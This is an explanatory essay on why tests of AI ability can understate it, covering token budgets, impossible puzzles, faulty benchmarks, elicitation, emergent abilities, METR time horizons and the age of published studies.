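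The larger gains also call for some caution. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, which are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also have margins of error of about 10 or 11 points either way. The main scores count a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they were not. As with repeated attempts, the higher figure is realistic only where answers are easy to check.

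They also recorded how unsuccessful runs ended, which helps to identify failures caused by the budget. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens would probably not have changed the result for many of those, at least in that scaffold. On TerminalBench, over a third of unsuccessful runs ran out of tokens, and these are much more likely to be false failures. A run can also end early because the agent chooses to stop. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) dealt with this by resuming each session until it had used 100 million tokens.

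### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Suppose a system needs a million tokens for every hour a task would take a skilled person. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it can make a full attempt at any task that would take the person less than two and a half hours, but it cannot finish a longer one, whatever its ability.

The real relationship is similar but less tidy. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and found the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to complete each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human would take, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. This means that when a task takes a human twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI used only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, so wasted tokens probably don't explain the pattern.

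AISI illustrates the law with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Those round figures rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1, thousands of tokens would become millions or tens of millions, not billions. The variation between tasks is also wide, and AISI has checked the law only for software and hacking. The general finding that longer tasks need more tokens is safer to rely on than any particular conversion rate.

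A token cap therefore understates the ability of the most capable models most, because it stops them from finishing long tasks that older models would fail anyway. AISI measured the effect on the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the frontier as a whole, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

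The budget also changes how fast AI appears to improve. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the old cap for consistency can underestimate both the newest model's ability and the rate of progress.

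The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest budget models can use has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. AISI says that newer models turn extra computing into larger gains. Both can be right if newer models improve at about the same rate per token as older ones but keep improving up to larger budgets.

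### Where more tokens did not help

HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where a larger token budget barely helped. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and extending the budget more than 600-fold added 0.3 points on average. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing a way into a network. A model giving medical advice in a text-only test can't check its answers in these ways.

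Even so, the flat curve is not a firm upper bound. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same 10 million tokens across ten separate attempts and counted a case as solved if the best attempt reached the median score, the share of cases solved rose from 50% to 78%. That gain again depends on someone picking the best answer, and the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau might reflect missing medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or the limits of the grading model.

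So evaluators can try a larger budget, but if it doesn't help, they have learned only about long single attempts. A medical database, a different scaffold or several independent answers might still help.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A system can also fail a test because the task is impossible. The best-known case is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple published in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues wanted tests whose difficulty they could adjust and whose answers a model was unlikely to have memorised, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved jumping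 checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers for every puzzle size.

As the puzzles grew, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. Near the collapse, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although most had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the findings.

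Critics, including Alex Lawsen in a widely read reply, raised two main objections. One was that the models had run out of room to write the answer. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 13 disks need more than 80,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,550, so even a model that worked through the moves several times before answering would have had room to spare. The limit can therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers, but not why failures began on shorter ones.

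Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did even worse, with trouble starting at four disks, because they tended to move the same disks back and forth without breaking any rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which studied the same puzzle, likewise concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

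The other, much more serious objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for all their larger puzzles and counted the impossible ones as failures by the models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved even those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty.

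This doesn't explain every River Crossing failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, also failed the version with three pairs and a two-person boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. The replication used a different model, so it cannot show how Claude would have done in a better test.

The evidence still shows that several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure in text, even when they were given the procedure or the work was split into pieces. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would complete a five-disk tower 73% of the time, a seven-disk tower 28% of the time and an eight-disk tower only 8% of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though its reasoning had not changed. Shojaee and colleagues have evidence against this simple account,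 because Claude went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Still, small errors can add up to a drop to zero, and better training or a program that checks each move might reduce them.

### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

Impossible puzzles are easy to overlook because a model's failure on them looks like any other failure. Wrong answer keys and badly written tests are easy to overlook for the same reason, and benchmarks that many developers rely on have contained both for years.

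SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real software projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Such a test might require a function name that the problem never mentions. That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had picked problems where faults were likely, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But these are the problems that someone would cite as evidence of what AI cannot do.

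The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. So the benchmark could produce false failures on some problems and false passes on others, and no single correction to the score would fix both. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability, and in September the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of its own benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. Mistakes are hard to catch in questions that only a few specialists can answer, because few people can check the official answers. If one official answer in ten is wrong, even a perfect mathematician will score no more than about 90%, and the missing 10% will look like a lasting limit on ability.

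Smaller faults come from the software that runs a test. McFadyen and colleagues left out three of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the scoring program did not reliably return a score. In their FrontierMath setup, a submitted program had 30 seconds to produce its answer, so a correct but slow program would fail.

A tester can look for such faults by checking that a person or program can pass each item. A short search program would have shown which River Crossing puzzles had no solution. For harder items, she can ask two experts to work independently and see whether the grader accepts both answers. She can start with the items that every model fails.

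### When elicitation has gone far enough

Someone can always suggest one more prompt, so a tester needs a rule for stopping. AISI is working on one for token budgets, which it calls the minimum informative budget. The tester raises the budget until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. Below that budget, a failure may only mean that the model needed more tokens. AISI has not yet settled on exact criteria.

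McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of whether a curve had levelled off. They took the increase in the score over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth counted as weak if the score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 60.6% at 10 million, the rate is 0.6/log₁₀(2), or about 2 points, so the curve still counts as rising. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's short hacking tasks at 50 million.

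The measure is sensitive to chance. On FrontierMath's twelve problems, each model had 60 runs per condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and puts the rate above 5. The absence of a late success could easily be luck. To cite a plateau as evidence of inability, a tester needs enough runs near the full budget to have a fair chance of seeing a late success.

Testing with large token budgets is expensive. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion tokens per model if every run uses its full budget. They found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, all stopped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive model generations. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict. Short runs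 can therefore help rank models, but failure in them is weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

Irregular proposed another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget that gives the lowest figure is sensible for an employer who wants tax returns prepared cheaply. Someone looking for evidence of inability should use a much larger budget, because even a rare and costly success would show that the system can do the task.

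A flat curve in one scaffold is also weak evidence about another, so testers need to vary more than the budget. AISI's elicitation protocol covers the rest of the setup. Researchers choose a baseline for comparison and a method of analysis, and run a small pilot. They find and fix any glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try prompt techniques until they run out of promising ones. They also report what did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The protocol leaves some of this to judgement, and AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft.

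A tester can stop looking for hidden ability when a qualified person or a reference model passes the test, the transcripts show no failures caused by refusals, format errors or broken tools, and a larger budget no longer raises the score. The last few substantial changes, such as a new scaffold or further training, should also have made no real difference. How substantial they need to be depends on who might use the model. AISI matches its elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. An accountant can do the same on a smaller scale by testing with the software her firm would use and the money it would spend.

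## Why later models succeed where earlier ones failed

Suppose the accountant has tested the model thoroughly. She has tried several prompts, supplied the tax software and raised the token budget, and a colleague has prepared correct returns from the same books. The model still gets nine in ten returns wrong, so she concludes that it can't do the task. A year later, the developer replaces it with a model that gets nine in ten right. Her conclusion was correct, but it applied only to the earlier model.

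### What developers change between generations

For most of its early training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Its predictions improve so regularly with a larger network and more computing that developers can forecast the average error before training starts. They have more trouble forecasting what the extra accuracy will let the model do. For example, the tax treatment of a van bought halfway through the year might appear in only a few hundred of the billions of documents, so a small model may learn the general rule but not this exception.

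Developers also change the training documents, removing junk and adding textbooks, specialist manuals and worked solutions. A model trained on few completed company returns may fail to fill one in for that reason alone.

A third change is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more probable. This works only if some attempts succeed. If a model gets 64 attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, it has a 47% chance of finding at least one correct answer. If each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to about 0.6%. So a model that gets one tax return in a hundred right is useless to an accountant, but it may be quite close to a model that gets most of them right.

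Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The data in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fit that account. Progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not noticeably on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test, but the test had only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch could have missed a change. Tax returns fall in between, because a program can check that the totals agree but can't easily determine whether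 a dinner was a business expense.

The remaining gains come at the time of use, when newer systems reason for longer before they answer and run in better scaffolds. These gains depend partly on training, because developers now train models to reason at length and to use tools. The AI Security Institute notes that on MirrorCode, an Epoch test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

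If the old model still fails with a longer reasoning budget or a new scaffold, the tester has some evidence that these changes aren't enough. She can't learn from that failure what a model trained with ten times the computation, on better documents or with more reinforcement learning could do, because that would be a different model.

### How steady improvement becomes sudden success

When METR introduced its measure of task length, it observed that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time almost always completed tasks that take a person a few minutes but rarely completed ones that take several hours.

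The simple calculation behind the Tower of Hanoi figures shows how a later model can succeed where an earlier one failed. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that any mistake fails the task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps | Length finished half the time |
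|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
| 97% | 78% | 38% | 2% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 92% | 73% | 28% | 69 steps |

Suppose three successive models score 90%, 97% and 99% on single steps. Someone who sees only these scores may think that progress is slowing down. On the 32-step task, the same models score 3%, 38% and 73%, and a tester may think that the second model has acquired a new ability. On the 128-step task, the first two models fail so often that they seem unable to do it.

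The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to one half. When mistakes are rare, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of finishing. If a developer halved its models' error rate every four months, that length would double every four months. This is one possible explanation for the exponential trend in METR's measurements.

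Real tasks differ from the model in two ways. First, their steps vary in difficulty. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 3% of the time, the system also finishes 3% of its attempts, but making it more reliable at the other 31 steps won't help. In the tax return, the hard step might be interpreting an unusual lease. To distinguish this case from a general lack of reliability, the tester has to look at where the failed attempts went wrong.

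METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains good evidence that difficulty varies even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

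Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets 90% of steps right at the first try and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes 72% of 32-step tasks instead of the 3% it would finish without repairs. A new model may therefore do much better on long tasks because it checks its work better, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

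### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in which the attacker already has a foothold and nobody is defending. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

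AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a saved version of the same model after further development, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI notes that ability can jump notably without a new release, so a model's name may not be enough to identify what somebody tested.

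If all 32 steps were equally hard and any mistake ended the attack, a model that averaged 16 steps would have a success rate of about 95% per step. It would need a rate of about 96% to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten. Under these assumptions, a model that averaged half the steps could complete most of its attacks after improving by only about three percentage points per step.

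The equal-step model fits this case only loosely. It implies that Opus 4.6 would have finished about a fifth of its attempts, but if most of its runs stopped at the same hard step, it could have had the same average with almost no chance of finishing. The samples are also small. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same success rate, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 out of 10 would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint also completed the second simulation, which is stronger evidence that it had improved.

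Computing budgets matter here too, since no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's result doesn't show how these models would do against a network with active defenders.

### The debate over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. In several families of models, accuracy at arithmetic with small numbers stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose steeply.

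The Word in Context test shows how easily people misdiagnose a failure. In this test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that this might be because it reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM had the same basic design but was trained with several times as much computation, and it beat chance.

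Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the grader accepts only the exact number, the score is roughly the success rate per digit raised to the fifth power, which gives the same steep curve as the 32-step task. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many changes would turn each answer into the right one, the improvement became much smoother. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models did better than chance. More than 92% of the apparent jumps they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match.

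This convincingly explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a tax bill with four of five digits right is still wrong. Partial scores are useful mainly because they can show that a model is getting closer. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, even with a continuous score, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

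Researchers then tried to predict success before it became visible, for example by measuring very low success rates. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept sampling answers from small models until one passed. A success rate of one in 10,000 looks like zero in an ordinary test, but if it rises to one in 1,000 in a slightly larger model, researchers can extrapolate the trend. Hu and Liu's team used such trends to closely predict a larger model's programming score before training it.

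In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models start to beat chance at a smaller size when they are fine-tuned (trained a little further on the task), and that more fine-tuning data lowers this size further. They used this shift to estimate when models would succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases the method worked for models with up to four times the training computation of the largest one they had used. But developers can increase computation by more than that between generations, and they can also change the data and reinforcement learning.

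Since then, the argument has moved from the size of models to the speed of progress over time, where the same scoring problem arises. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. A higher score is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. If this is right, claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall" depend on the choice of scale. The table of step success rates gives this view some support, since progress across the same three models seems to slow down in one column and speed up in another. Even so, an employer who needs all 32 steps has good reason to prefer the score for the whole task.

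### METR's time horizons

METR's scale is human working time. For each task, METR estimates how long a skilled person would take, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

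METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary site that quotes METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours (95% interval 2.7 to 10.4) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

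The widening intervals show that METR was running out of hard enough tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the best models were failing very few. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

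AISI ran into the same problem with its hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Such results can establish a lower bound on a model's time horizon, but they can't show how far it extends beyond the longest task.

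Estimates of the pace have nevertheless been fairly consistent since late 2024. Each estimate is conditional, and a larger token budget alone would make AISI's trend steeper.

| Series | Doubling time | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | Few models |
| AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out; the next two models beat the trend |
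| METR's software tasks at 80% success, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 4 months if Mythos Preview is included |
| METR's updated tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Mostly estimated human times |

The newest figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

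A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, gave the same pace and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing and could no longer expand so fast. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best design, from Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to estimate how fast the models are improving at them.

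Companies' own records are another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That is fast progress, but a system with a horizon of a working week should do far better on tasks of a few hours. The comparison over time is also imperfect, because researchers may give agents harder or different work as the models improve.

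In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam uses these records and similar ones from Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

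Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Its series is good evidence that newer models soon succeed at long, well-specified software tasks that earlier ones failed, but much weaker evidence about ordinary work.

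### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of the problems with saturated tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. When models reach the top of one benchmark, harder ones still separate them, if enough models have been tested on both the easier and the harder benchmarks.

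Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the index's leaders.

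Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. These doubling times are close to METR's own, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the models that METR had measured.

Whether the pace has recently increased is in dispute. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November they reported that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

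The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos without lastingly speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check the result. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The faster pace is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of it comes from AI.

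### Where newer models do worse

AISI finds that, on average, newer models solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently and sometimes use fewer tokens. But on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, they do worse than their predecessors.

Chance could explain some of these declines. If two models each succeed half the time on a task and each gets five runs, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. Other declines may be real, because training that improves one kind of work can damage another. Mowshowitz thinks this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* as solving extremely hard problems but often misjudging what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice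 to work with".

Regressions complicate claims of both inability and ability. An older model may be able to do a task that the newest one fails, so a tester who wants to know what today's AI can do should include some older models. And if the accountant relies on one model for her returns, she should test the replacement on a few old sets of books before she switches.

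## What happened when claims of inability were tested again

### How old the evidence usually is

Someone who wants to know whether AI can read a scan or check a contract will probably look for published studies. Most of those studies tested models that were already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model sorted the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law or coding.

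Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the most capable model tested in each paper trailed the best model publicly available on the date of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 10.45 points is roughly nine months of progress.

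They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. Few abstracts give the test conditions. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% state whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical cases without tools or web search. In their example, the abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and newspapers report that AI in general fails at it.

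The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that a test took place 180 days before publication, because more than 80% of the papers they could read in full do not give its date. If they assume a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model that has a score, the median is 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. These papers may not be typical, since medical researchers give the date far more often than researchers who study coding. However, the gap keeps growing after the test. If they assume no delay, which comes close to comparing each model with the frontier on the day of publication, the median is 14.84 points.

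Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say whether any conclusion would change. They also found no sign that papers with negative findings used models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. But age weakens a negative finding more than a positive one. If an old model could do a task, a newer one probably can too, apart from the occasional regression, but if the old model failed, someone has to test the newer one to find out whether it can.

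### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had continued badly. In one, everyone in the town of Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield, but GPT-2 failed to conclude that Peter loves Susan. Marcus argued that the model's answers were unreliable because it had no clear sense of what concepts mean. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one example, a person pours some grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote next that the person was dead.

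The blogger Scott Alexander tried both lists on newer versions of GPT-3 in 2022 and judged that they got most of the prompts right. In 2025, a reader on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, told Marcus that current models handled all the GPT-2 examples, and pasted in a correct proof that Peter loves Susan.

The lists are weak evidence both of what the models couldn't do and of later improvement, because Marcus chose prompts that the models had failed. Suppose a model gets each of forty prompts right half the time, and a critic publishes the twenty it happened to get wrong. The same model would get about ten of those right on a second try without having improved. To measure progress, a tester would have to run the old model again alongside the new one and score both by a rule fixed in advance. Still, people who use current models would not attribute the models' success on the Springfield question to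 luck.

Marcus replied that developers can train on examples that everyone knows, an objection that applies to every retest. He also said that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not stop models from making false statements and reasoning badly. Correct answers to the old lists don't refute that claim. He may have been right about data alone, since developers have also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning since then. But the lists were still a poor guide for readers who wanted to know what AI would soon be able to do.

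A harder challenge that Marcus set in 2014 is still in dispute. He asked for a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character considered having someone killed. Marcus says nobody has met it. Some of the blog's readers thought a current model could surely do so with a transcript, and one pointed out that YouTube already has a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video. Another replied that a transcript leaves out the acting, and that a proper test would need an unpublished script because a model could repeat what fans had written about a famous series. None of them reported running such a test.

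### Planning puzzles

Planning researchers have kept much better records. *PlanBench* (2022) is a set of tests built mainly around Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to build the required stacks. It also includes disguised versions that replace the names of the objects and moves with misleading words or random strings, so "pick up" might become "attack". The rules stay the same, so the disguised puzzles are no harder for a conventional planning program, but they are harder for a model that relies on familiar words about blocks.

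The researchers behind the benchmark tested new models on the same 600 small puzzles, which have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 moves. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that GPT-4 solved about 35% and that the best standard model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the disguised puzzles, no standard model reached 5%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguise back into blocks, GPT-4 solved only 10%. This seemed to be solid evidence of inability, because the tests covered many models and a large sample, and the disguised puzzles checked for superficial success.

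OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a week before. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case o1-preview had seen the old disguise in training, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one from random strings. It solved 37.3% of the puzzles in the new disguise, and earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study of o1, added a second kind of puzzle with more possible moves at each step. On this kind, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

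The model also had clear limits. On 110 larger Blocksworld puzzles that needed at least 20 moves, its score fell to 23.6%. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 puzzles impossible, it recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. It also cost about $42 per hundred puzzles, compared with less than $2 for any of the standard models. A free planning program solved all 600 puzzles in about a quarter of a second each.

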